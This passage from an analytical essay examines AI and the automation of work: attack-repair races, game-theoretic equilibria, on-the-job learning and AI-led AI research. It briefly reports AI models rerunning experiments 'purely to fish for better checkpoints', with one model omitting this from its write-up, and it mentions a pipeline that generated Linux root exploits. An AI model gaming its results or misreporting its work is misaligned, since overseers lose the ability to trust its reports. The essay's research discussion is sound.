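- The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system produced 948 working attacks on the Linux operating system for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

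Much of this novelty is fairly shallow. The five most common weaknesses that Verizon found on the government's list include reading past the end of a block of memory and using memory after the program has released it. Programmers have known about these mistakes for decades. Each flaw is a new case of a familiar kind, so an AI system could find many of them with crystallized skill, for attackers or defenders. Talking a help desk into resetting a password isn't new either. The defenders' main problem seems to be having too many gaps to close in time.

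### A race between finding gaps and closing them

A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a gap, defenders then need *r* days to close it, and the attackers start looking for another one. The share of the time during which a gap is open is

*r* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

| Time attackers need | Repair in 43 days | Repair in 10 days | Repair in 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
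| 30 days | 59% | 25% | 3% |
| 5 days | 90% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 50% |

If attackers need five days to find a new attack, cutting the repair time from ten days to one reduces the share of time the defending system is vulnerable from 67 to 17 percent. The system doesn't need to work out a response itself, because its developer can retrain or patch it and release a new version. Frequent retraining can therefore replace adaptation within the system, although a system that learned lastingly from each attack might respond even faster.

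If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, the share of time a gap is open stays the same. If attackers then take half a day to find a gap and defenders take a day to close it, a gap is still open 67 percent of the time. Defenders gain only if AI speeds up repair more than attack, and the figures for 2025 moved in the opposite direction.

Fast repair also costs more, partly because attackers go back to searching sooner, which leads to more repairs. With *a* = 5, a ten-day repair time means about 24 repairs a year and a one-day repair time about 61. At $10,000 a repair, that is $240,000 against $610,000 a year, before paying anything extra for speed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix them stagnates, and that the backlog has already forced some reporting programs to close. In Tseng and colleagues'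 nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, so a defender who wants to find gaps before attackers do may have to pay for the search, which is most of the computing.

The model makes defense look too easy in some ways. In it, there is only one gap at a time and defenders notice it at once, but real software has many gaps, and a careful thief may go unnoticed for months. The model also holds *a* constant. If a repair covers only one variant of an attack, as in Go, attackers may find the next variant much faster than the first. On the other hand, repairs that cover a whole class of attacks would make *a* longer each time, and an open gap does no harm unless somebody uses it. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, KataGo could become impractical to exploit.

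### Strategies that cannot be beaten

Game theory provides a good reply to all this. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, there is always a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows it completely. A player using such an equilibrium strategy never needs to adapt.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time. An opponent who studies it for years will still break even on average. If someone plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each, an opponent who always plays paper will win 40 percent of games and lose 30 percent. At a dollar a game, the opponent makes 10 cents per game on average. Game theorists call this amount the strategy's exploitability, and it is zero for an equilibrium strategy.

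Poker programs showed that this works in a game that takes people years to learn. In 2015 Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It was so close to an equilibrium that a person couldn't reliably detect its remaining weakness in a lifetime of play. Two years later Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the version without bet limits. But Libratus only approximated an equilibrium, and the professionals probed it by day with unusual bet sizes. Each night it computed better responses to some of those bets, so it also relied on repairing its strategy quickly.

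Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy exists, but nobody has found it. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in tiny games such as three-card Kuhn poker, but Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, is too large for that. Idealized forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium. KataGo's training evidently hadn't reached one, even though it had produced a program that no human could beat by ordinary means.

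Some adversarial work is similar enough to these games that the reply applies. Suppose a shopkeeper could save $1,000 by hiding income but would pay a $4,000 penalty if an audit found it. If the tax authority audits 20 percent of returns at random, cheating gains nothing on average (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $4,000 = 0), even for a shopkeeper who knows the rule. But the calculation assumes that an audit always finds hidden income. Someone who invents a way to hide income that audits miss changes these payoffs, and the 20 percent rule no longer deters them.

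Bargaining mostly falls outside the result because both sides can gain from a deal. Suppose two people each write down how much of $100 they want, and each gets that amount only if the demands total no more than $100. Demands of $60 and $40 are an equilibrium, and so are demands of $50 each. A machine that always demands $60 is following an equilibrium strategy, but it gets nothing when the other person has settled on $50. To reach a deal, it has to work out what that person will accept.

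Markets have many participants, and the guarantee fails with as few as three. In one simple game, three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy, and a player who does so breaks even on average when the others also choose at random. But if the other two secretly agree to match each other every time, the random player is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of a dollar a round. Traders can have the same effect without conspiring if many of them read the same research.

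War usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, so it isn't zero-sum, and it often involves allies who may change sides. The list of possible moves isn't fixed either. An army can calculate the best mix of known tactics and then face a weapon it didn't account for. Computer security has the same problem, because an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw that the defender didn't know about.

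Machines can still do well where the guarantee doesn't hold. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker by combining a fixed basic strategy with search during play. It didn't adapt to individual opponents. But the game's rules were fixed and its opponents couldn't openly cooperate, which makes six-player poker an easier case than most markets.

### How many jobs are mainly adversarial

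Few people spend most of their working time contending with an opponent. The estimate below uses rounded American employment figures from the mid-2020s, with guesses where official statistics don't separate the relevant workers. It compares the number of these workers with a total of about 163 million, including the armed forces.

| Group | Workers |
|---|---|
| Active-duty military | 1.3 million |
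| Police officers and detectives | 0.8 million |
| Lawyers who mainly handle disputes (assumed to be half) | 0.4 million |
| Information security analysts | 0.2 million |
| Fraud investigators and professional traders (a guess) | 0.2 million |
| Narrow total | 2.9 million (about 2%) |
| Security guards, other lawyers, insurance claims adjusters, professional buyers and wholesale sales representatives | 4.0 million |
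| Broad total | 6.9 million (about 4%) |

Even the narrow total includes many hours with no opponent, such as those a soldier spends repairing trucks or a detective spends writing reports. Opponents alone are therefore unlikely to keep machines from doing most of today's paid tasks. They matter more if adversarial work is a bottleneck, for example if a bank can't let an AI system make payments until somebody can protect the system from fraud.

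The count also leaves out people who face opponents only occasionally. The bakery's accountant isn't in an adversarial occupation, but she may notice a flour invoice from a supplier nobody has heard of. Automation could make this part of her job harder, because fraudsters can practise on their own copy of a widely sold model for as long as they like. An invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the others too until the developer retrains the model, whereas an accountant who falls for a fake invoice loses money only for her own clients. Weaknesses can even carry over between different systems. Wang and colleagues' adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two other superhuman Go programs.

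## Learning on the job, and whether AI research could supply it

Much of what an experienced employee knows is true only of one workplace. After two years with the bakery, the accountant knows that the owner forgets to send fuel receipts, that one supplier sends every invoice twice, and that "urgent" in the owner's emails means by Friday. Learning these facts doesn't involve the kind of unfamiliar problem that might call for fluid intelligence, but a developer who trains one model for all customers can't teach them in advance. The model would have to learn them after its release, as a new employee learns them on the job.

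### Patel's case

Patel thinks the ability to learn on the job is the main reason companies still need people. His estimate that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in June 2025 depends on this view. He compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and leave after their first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but Patel argues that users can teach a model only through written instructions.

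Patel found that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he showed it his own versions. The next session started from nothing. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including tracking down the receipts, and that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work.

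Patel went further in December 2025, in an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use Excel or a web browser, one skill at a time. He argued that this spending was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AI that could do nearly all office work was not close. He expected some company to release an early form of lasting learning in 2026, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

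The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Under the costs and wages assumed earlier, training on even the rarest of a million kinds of task could pay for itself within a year. A company would buy that training even if it expected models to learn the skill unaided two years later. We can therefore infer something from its purchases about its plans for the next year or two, but little about 2030.

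Patel's example from biology is more persuasive. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook image recognition problem and easy to train for. But each lab prepares its slides differently, so each would need its own training run, and another for the next small task peculiar to that lab. People are worth hiring partly because they don't need separate training runs like these. Such tasks are at the far end of the tail described earlier, where each one is too rare to pay for its own training, even if together they fill much of the day.

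### Learning and reasoning can come apart

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Two years later Molaison scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. He could presumably have solved many of Cattell's puzzles, but an employer would have had to explain the job to him again every morning. Even lasting improvement involves more than one ability, since he got better over several days at tracing a star in a mirror without remembering that he had tried it before.

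To learn from a mistake at work, someone has to notice that something went wrong, work out why, and keep the lesson in a form that changes what they do next time. Working out why may take fluid intelligence if the kind of mistake is unfamiliar, but keeping the lesson doesn't. Learning on the job therefore seems to be a separate ability that sometimes draws on fluid intelligence.

In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt made a related distinction between intelligence over short feedback loops, which IQ tests measure, and intelligence over long ones. He noted that the two are closely correlated in people, but that AI is relatively worse at the long kind. A model that gets better at novel puzzles may therefore not get better at learning a job.

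Tests from 2026 show some of this contrast. Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes one in which an agent must measure the thermal properties of an unknown material, using a simulator and four experiments of its own design. In some versions, the simulator leaves out part of the real physics. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled those versions reliably at default settings, so the best models can discover within a session that a tool is misleading them. But *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience when Epoch AI had them play a complex board game repeatedly. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 was available then, so newer models may do better.

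### Four substitutes for lasting learning

Suppose the bakery's owner tells a model that floor tiles count as a cost of the flat, except for the ones in the shop's bathroom. The simplest way to preserve this instruction is to put the record of all past conversations into the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. The model then applies the exception in every later session, without any change to the model itself. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research group Forethought thinks that learning from context takes far fewer examples than training a model from scratch, but still has some big weaknesses.

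The obvious weakness is length. If an accountant reads and writes 20,000 words a day, a context of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, fills up in 37 working days. Software then has to discard something, and what it discards can greatly affect performance. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using a sixth as much output. In this case, much of what looked like an inability to learn came from the software around the model. But better software can't recover information that nobody typed, such as what the owner said on the phone.

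Another substitute is written memory. The model, or software around it, summarizes each session and loads the summary into the next one. This takes much less space, but the summarizer has to guess which details will matter. Patel found that the programming agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement the two had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. Losses also build up when each summary replaces the last. If the model wrote a summary every half hour, and each kept 95 percent of the lessons in the previous one, only about 44 percent of the first lessons would remain after eight hours (0.95^16).

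A firm can avoid this by storing the full record and letting the model search it, but the model needs a cue to search. If this month's invoices contain no sign that tiles were ever a problem, the model may never search the record for them.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of finished work that the firm has collected. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its output resembles the examples. A developer could do this in stages, first for accounting, then for one country's tax rules, then for one firm and one department. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this an easy-to-use feature.

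Much workplace feedback is hard to use for fine-tuning because it doesn't come as examples. An employee told that "this client hates jargon" would change their next letter, but to fine-tune a model, somebody has to turn the remark into a set of suitable letters. If a model needs 1,000 corrected examples and a manager corrects five a day, collecting them takes 200 working days. Training on a narrow set of examples can also damage other skills. And as long as general models improve every few months, a firm may do better to wait for the next one than to customize the current one.

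The remaining substitute is reinforcement learning from the results of real work, such as whether a client accepts a tax return. Patel doubted that this could resemble human learning. His editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what worked, and nobody had to build them a practice environment for each part of the job.

Greenblatt disagreed. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they look at the result themselves. The brain then makes an adjustment much like an update in reinforcement learning. On this view, a model could learn the same way, and current models differ from people only in degree. Models judge their own work less reliably, especially once training rewards them for work they rate highly, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt thought models were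 improving at both, although he admitted that there wasn't great public evidence of recent gains in reinforcement learning algorithms.

If a model learns a hundred times less from each attempt than a person does, it needs more than eight years of experience to learn what a bookkeeper learns in the first month. But a hundred copies doing the same job can gain that experience in a month if they share what they learn. Sharing helps with tax rules, which are the same for every client, but not with the habits of the bakery's owner, because only one copy works for her. The difference in degree could therefore be unimportant for skills that apply to every client but decisive for those specific to one.

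Privacy makes it harder to share what a model learns on the job. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses commonly promise never to train on their customers' data. Under such a promise, a model can keep notes for one customer but can't apply what it learns there at other firms.

In late 2026, models with these aids still fell short of good employees on work that depended on context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. They graded the work by the standards they would apply to a person, and the models had to gather the context themselves. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A low score can have many causes, so this doesn't show how much better the models would do if they remembered more.

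### Inventing a better learner

Forethought accepts that today's methods would need enormous amounts of data to automate the whole economy, but it expects AI to replace them. In its scenario, AI becomes able to do AI research, and progress inside data centres speeds up sharply with little new hardware. The automated researchers then invent a learning method at least as sample-efficient as human learning, so AI could learn most jobs from about as much experience as people need.

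Patel finds this hard to believe, and asks in the December essay how an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. But a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it, just as an engineer can design an aircraft without being able to fly. Forethought expects the first useful automated researchers to be uneven, with many fast copies and broad knowledge making up for poor sample efficiency. Patel's doubt has more force if the research itself requires the missing ability, as it might, because each discovery creates new techniques that no training data covers.

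Forethought calls this problem the *paradigm tax*. Current models can work with the transformer, the network design they are built on, because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI invents a successor to the transformer, no such material will exist for it at first. An AI that learns inefficiently may then match human researchers on older techniques but fall behind them on the new ones. It could write the missing tutorials itself, but this uses computing power, and training on text written by AI often works less well than training on text written by people.

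The tax arises essentially because AI relies on crystallized skill in a field whose methods change. Forethought expects it to slow progress until AI can master a technique from a few descriptions. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the time the speed-up takes.

It separates these problems into three kinds of shortage:

- A shortage of *quantity* means too few examples of a kind the developer already has, such as programming tasks of a given difficulty.
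- A shortage of *quality* means that the examples show a skill performed less well than the developer wants. This gets harder to fix once AI surpasses the best people, because developers can no longer improve the data by copying experts.
- A shortage of *coverage* means that some skill is missing altogether. For example, a developer might have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of anybody building one.

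Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to limit the speed-up, because better software gets the same capabilities from less data. The data's coverage matters most for the rest of the economy, since an AI trained to do AI research will have trained on little data from most other jobs.

### Three hundred years of recordings

To fill that gap, Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads for four months. This gives

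1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years of experience

No person has worked in a job for nearly that long, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people would have plenty of material. But most of the people making the recordings would work for different employers, and pooling their recordings helps only with situations that those employers share. The table shows the average number of times a situation would appear.

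| How often one worker meets the situation | In all 1,000 recordings, if every workplace has it | In one worker's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 17,000 | 17 |
| Once a year | 333 | 0.33 |
| Once in 50 years | 7 | 0.007 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.33 | 0.0003 |

The recordings would cover almost everything common to a trade, including problems that most workers never see. They would usually miss anything that happens once a year at a single firm, such as the bakery's annual argument with its landlord. Forethought acknowledges that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, and expects AI to learn them as an apprentice does, by shadowing the person who has the job. A new employee would also miss the argument in their first four months. An AI with humanlike learning could ask about it and remember the answer, which matters more than having seen it.

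Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year. That year begins after the speed-up in research, so the estimate doesn't give a calendar date. It assumes that firms will agree to hand over their data, which many now refuse to do because the data set them apart from competitors. Forethought proposes exclusive deals in which the trained AI works only for the firm that supplied the recordings, and expects the remaining firms to give in once a competitor has automated. This seems plausible for call centres but less so for hospitals, where pat
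ients' privacy and the law also matter.

The argument also requires a learning method developed on digital tasks to work in ordinary jobs. Forethought points out that trained networks transfer poorly but learning methods transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both, and the transformer, first developed for text, also works for images, sound and robots. Forethought's most striking example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savanna but can also do string theory. That example deserves less weight than the others, because only a species whose brains had transferred this well could discuss the question.

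If Forethought is right, machines would automate most work by acquiring what Chollet calls intelligence, the efficient learning of new skills, so AI companies wouldn't have to teach each skill separately. The forecast therefore doesn't support the view that crystallized skill is enough on its own. At most, crystallized skill might be enough for the AI research that comes first, which is the stage Forethought is least confident about. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay automating AI research, because models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgment.

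### How well AI does AI research

AI agents do well when a research task has a clear score. The company Prime Intellect asked agents to find ways to train a small language model to a fixed standard in fewer steps. They started with a method that took 3,290 steps and no information about better methods except that one existed. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat its human baseline, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

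*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, tests them and builds on the best. It found a training method that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 for the standard one, and a recipe that cut the time to train another small model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. But its ideas tended to stop improving early. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the model that proposed ideas, its average idea got better but its best did not, because the model converged on simple ideas. A new learning method would depend on the best idea, so this result is discouraging for Forethought's route, though the experiment dates from January 2026.

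Epoch AI set a task closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It chose a recent human-made technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The technique is a small step toward the kind of learning that Patel finds missing. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the technique, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new training method that would beat a strong baseline.

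On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its own in its write-up. This affects whether running many copies can make up for weak research ability. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of a real discovery, and a fifth of the failed attempts look like successes on paper. A thousand copies would produce 10 discoveries and 198 false alarms, and somebody would have to tell them apart. Repeating the experiments would do that, but it would leave less computing power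 for new attempts.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also fell short of the original result, even though their training data probably included the paper. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. Poor execution therefore explains some of the shortfall.

The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect. Owen and Bye picked a human technique because it had worked, but most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer test would give human researchers the same baseline and budget and count how many found a technique as good. The comparison is still relevant to Forethought's forecast, though, because the research speed-up it describes needs AI to match the successes of a whole field.

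Kirgis and colleagues used questions without a fixed score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistics, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' work and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

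The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. They also had access to AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into the setup rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims but kept the same approach.

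These failures resemble what Patel describes, since the agents learned little from good feedback. The end of a session didn't cause them, so a better memory alone might not have helped. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or just got stuck on an early idea. The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are a small sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

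Stronger models have appeared since. Clark's *ImportAI 449* reports that the best agents' score on one benchmark for training small models rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 23.2 percent within months, compared with 51.1 percent for human teams. In a November 2026 test, five models had 12 hours each on 25 machine-learning research problems and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five fell below the target.

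### What Claude does inside Anthropic

AI companies see more of this work than outside testers do, and their own figures suggest faster change. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1 percent in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

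Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into a hierarchy. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. Claude might overstate its own contribution, but that bias would have to grow a lot in six months to explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent.

The bottleneck formula from earlier can convert a share of tasks into a gain in speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the tasks in unlimited amounts and researchers moved to the rest, research would be 1.35 times as fast with an elasticity near 0, and 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5. This estimate leaves out the time people spend supervising Claude and the help they get from it on other tasks. Still, it fits Anthropic's own judgment that month, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*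 (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

Some evidence also suggests that Claude's research judgment is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly at a harder task, which was deciding, days into a project, that the whole approach had failed.

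In June, Anthropic believed Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Building an AI that learns as efficiently as a person might well require such a shift. If it does, Claude could lead a growing share of research for some time without bringing that AI much closer. But if many incremental improvements to context, memory and reinforcement learning are enough, as Greenblatt's reply suggests they might be, Claude is already doing the kind of research that could produce it.

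## New kinds of work and how quickly machines could learn them

A machine that could do every job people have today might still be unable to do the jobs of 2046. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories, offices and hospitals, often to do jobs that hadn't existed before. People might never run out of work if they keep finding new kinds faster than machines can learn them.

### How much of today's work is new

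Tawil's figure that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940 comes from Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*. It refers to detailed job titles rather than whole occupations. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 titles, which its staff use to classify the jobs people describe on census forms. When an answer that fits no existing title keeps coming up, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already there.

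A job title can enter the index long after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but the index did not include "airplane designer" until 1950 or "sommelier" until 2010.

The Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so the 60 percent is an estimate. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, this method would count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

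The estimate that 60 percent of workers in 2018 held job titles introduced since 1940 is probably too high. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same economists, uses what American workers wrote on their survey forms between 2011 and 2023. It finds 18.3 percent of workers in titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. If the older method exaggerates new work since 1940 by the same proportion, the true figure for 2018 is about 33 percent. The error may be smaller for older titles, which have had more time to attract workers. The direct count is also deliberately cautious in matching answers to new titles, so it may miss some new work.

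Even a new job title need not involve a new kind of problem. According to the 2024 paper, new work often consists of new expertise in an existing activity, such as electrical work on solar panels, or of a niche that has grown, such as nail care. In the 2026 data, only about a third of people in new work have titles linked to technology, and the other titles include conference planner and drama therapist. Drama therapy looks more like a new combination of theatre and therapy than a new kind of problem.

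### New tasks inside existing jobs

Job titles also don't reflect new tasks in old jobs. An accountant who starts checking tax returns prepared by AI still has the same job title. According to Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 43 percent of workers in the European Union said in 2024 that technology had created new tasks in their job to at least some extent, and 31 percent said it had removed tasks.

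Eurofound concludes that technology creates more tasks than it removes, but its survey counted the workers who gained or lost tasks, not the tasks themselves. Someone who lost ten tasks and gained one would count once as a gain and once as a loss. The survey also covered only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to a machine and not found a new one. Only 12 percent of workers used generative AI, so most of the answers are probably about older technology.

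For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about AI chatbots in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, rising to about 17 percent where employers promoted chatbot use. These tasks included drafting content with a chatbot, checking its output and writing policies for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Some of the new tasks exist only because chatbots make mistakes, so better AI could soon eliminate them.

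### New tasks as an offset to automation

In 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a model in which new tasks can make up for the ones that machines take over. It arranges tasks in a line from oldest to newest. Machines do the older tasks and people do the newer ones, where they have an advantage. Automation moves the boundary toward the newer end, but inventors keep adding tasks at that end, and these replace the oldest ones. If the line always has length 1, then

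share of tasks people do = *N* − *I*

where *N* is the position of the newest task and *I* is the position of the newest task that machines do. In the simplest version, where every task receives the same share of spending, this is also workers' share of income.

Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks. If machines take over another 3 percent of all tasks each year and inventors create new tasks for people equal to only 1 percent, people will do 40 percent after ten years. If the new tasks also equal 3 percent, people's share will stay at 60 percent.

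Automation and the creation of new tasks can stay in balance without planning. When automation outpaces new tasks, labor becomes cheaper relative to machines, so inventors gain less from automating tasks and more from creating new ones for people. But if machines become cheap enough, automating every task becomes profitable and the balance fails.

Autor and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing the wording of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled what workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what they produce. For example, a patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automating laundry work, while one for strengthening fingernails counted as augmenting nail technicians' work. New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents reduced employment and didn't lead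 to new titles, so automating a task doesn't seem to be enough to create a new one. The job losses linked to automation appear to have grown since 1980, while the gains from augmentation have not.

### The race to learn a new task

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new tasks. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as engines took over their work and no new work for them appeared.

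People's advantage may come from fluid intelligence. They can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples, while AI has usually needed a lot of data. If AI surpassed people in fluid intelligence and cost no more to employ, it could learn each new task at least as quickly as they do. There would then be no period when only people could do the task, and they would run out of new jobs to move into, no matter how many new tasks appeared.

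A simple calculation shows how the speed of learning affects the amount of work left. Suppose machines can already do all older tasks, and each new task stays out of their reach for the same number of years. Then

share of tasks left to people = share of tasks that are new each year × years before machines learn them

| New tasks each year | 20-year delay | 5-year delay | 1-year delay | 1-month delay |
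|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 8% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 40% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 100% | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent is roughly the 18.3 percent of workers in new job titles divided by the 48 years from 1970 to 2018. It is probably too low, since it leaves out new tasks in old jobs. But if it is even roughly right, most people have work today because machines still can't do many old tasks, and new tasks account for much less of that work. If AI learned the old tasks, new ones would have to appear much faster than in the past to keep most people in work.

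People also need time to learn new tasks. If a worker needs two years to learn a task and machines need three, retraining gives the worker one year of work before machines can do the task too. If machines need only 18 months, they will learn the task before the worker does, so retraining isn't worthwhile.

Wages suggest that new expertise spreads slowly among people. In Autor and colleagues' 2026 paper, workers whose job titles entered the index between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 5 percent more than similar workers in old titles. The difference was about 1.6 percent for titles from 1980 to 2000 and slightly negative for titles from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues attribute this pattern to new skills being scarce at first and losing value as more people learn them, although the newest jobs may pay more for other reasons. If their explanation is right, new skills stayed scarce for decades.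 An AI system could end the scarcity much sooner, because a skill learned by one copy can be transferred to all the others.

The same data show that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same detailed occupation. We would expect this if learning ability gives people their advantage, but young workers also have more years left to benefit from training.

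### Short delays without fluid intelligence

Weak fluid intelligence in machines might not protect people's jobs for long, because a job with a new title may consist mostly of old tasks. If eight of the ten tasks in a solar electrician's job are ordinary electrical work, a robot that could already do that work could do those eight as soon as the job appeared.

Firms can also design new tasks for machines from the start. Online advertising, for example, created the task of bidding for space on a web page as it loads, which software does in a fraction of a second and people could never have done at that speed. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may create new tasks for machines, but they couldn't measure those tasks. The record of new job titles therefore leaves out work that went straight to machines. Such work may become more common as firms plan new services around AI, with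 written instructions and results that are easy to check.

Even when people have to do a new kind of work before machines can learn it, retraining the machines could be quick. If a government introduced a new tax, accountants would use their fluid intelligence to work out how to handle it. A developer could record them at work, much as Forethought proposes for existing jobs, and perhaps have a trained model within six months.

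If 2 percent of tasks are new each year and machines take six months to learn them, people are left with 1 percent of tasks. Fluid intelligence could at most reduce that 1 percent to zero, so it makes little difference to whether machines do most tasks. It could matter much more for growth, because the last 1 percent might be a bottleneck. Displaced workers might also need more than six months to learn the new tasks, in which case they couldn't relieve the bottleneck by switching to them.

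Many new tasks start out too small to justify this kind of training. In the earlier example, training a model on one kind of task cost $440,000. If 50 specialists earn $80,000 each and spend 5 percent of their time on a new task, that work costs $200,000 a year in wages. The training would take more than two years to pay for itself, and the task might have changed by then. Fluid intelligence would be most useful for tasks like this, because a machine that could work out the task for itself wouldn't need the training.

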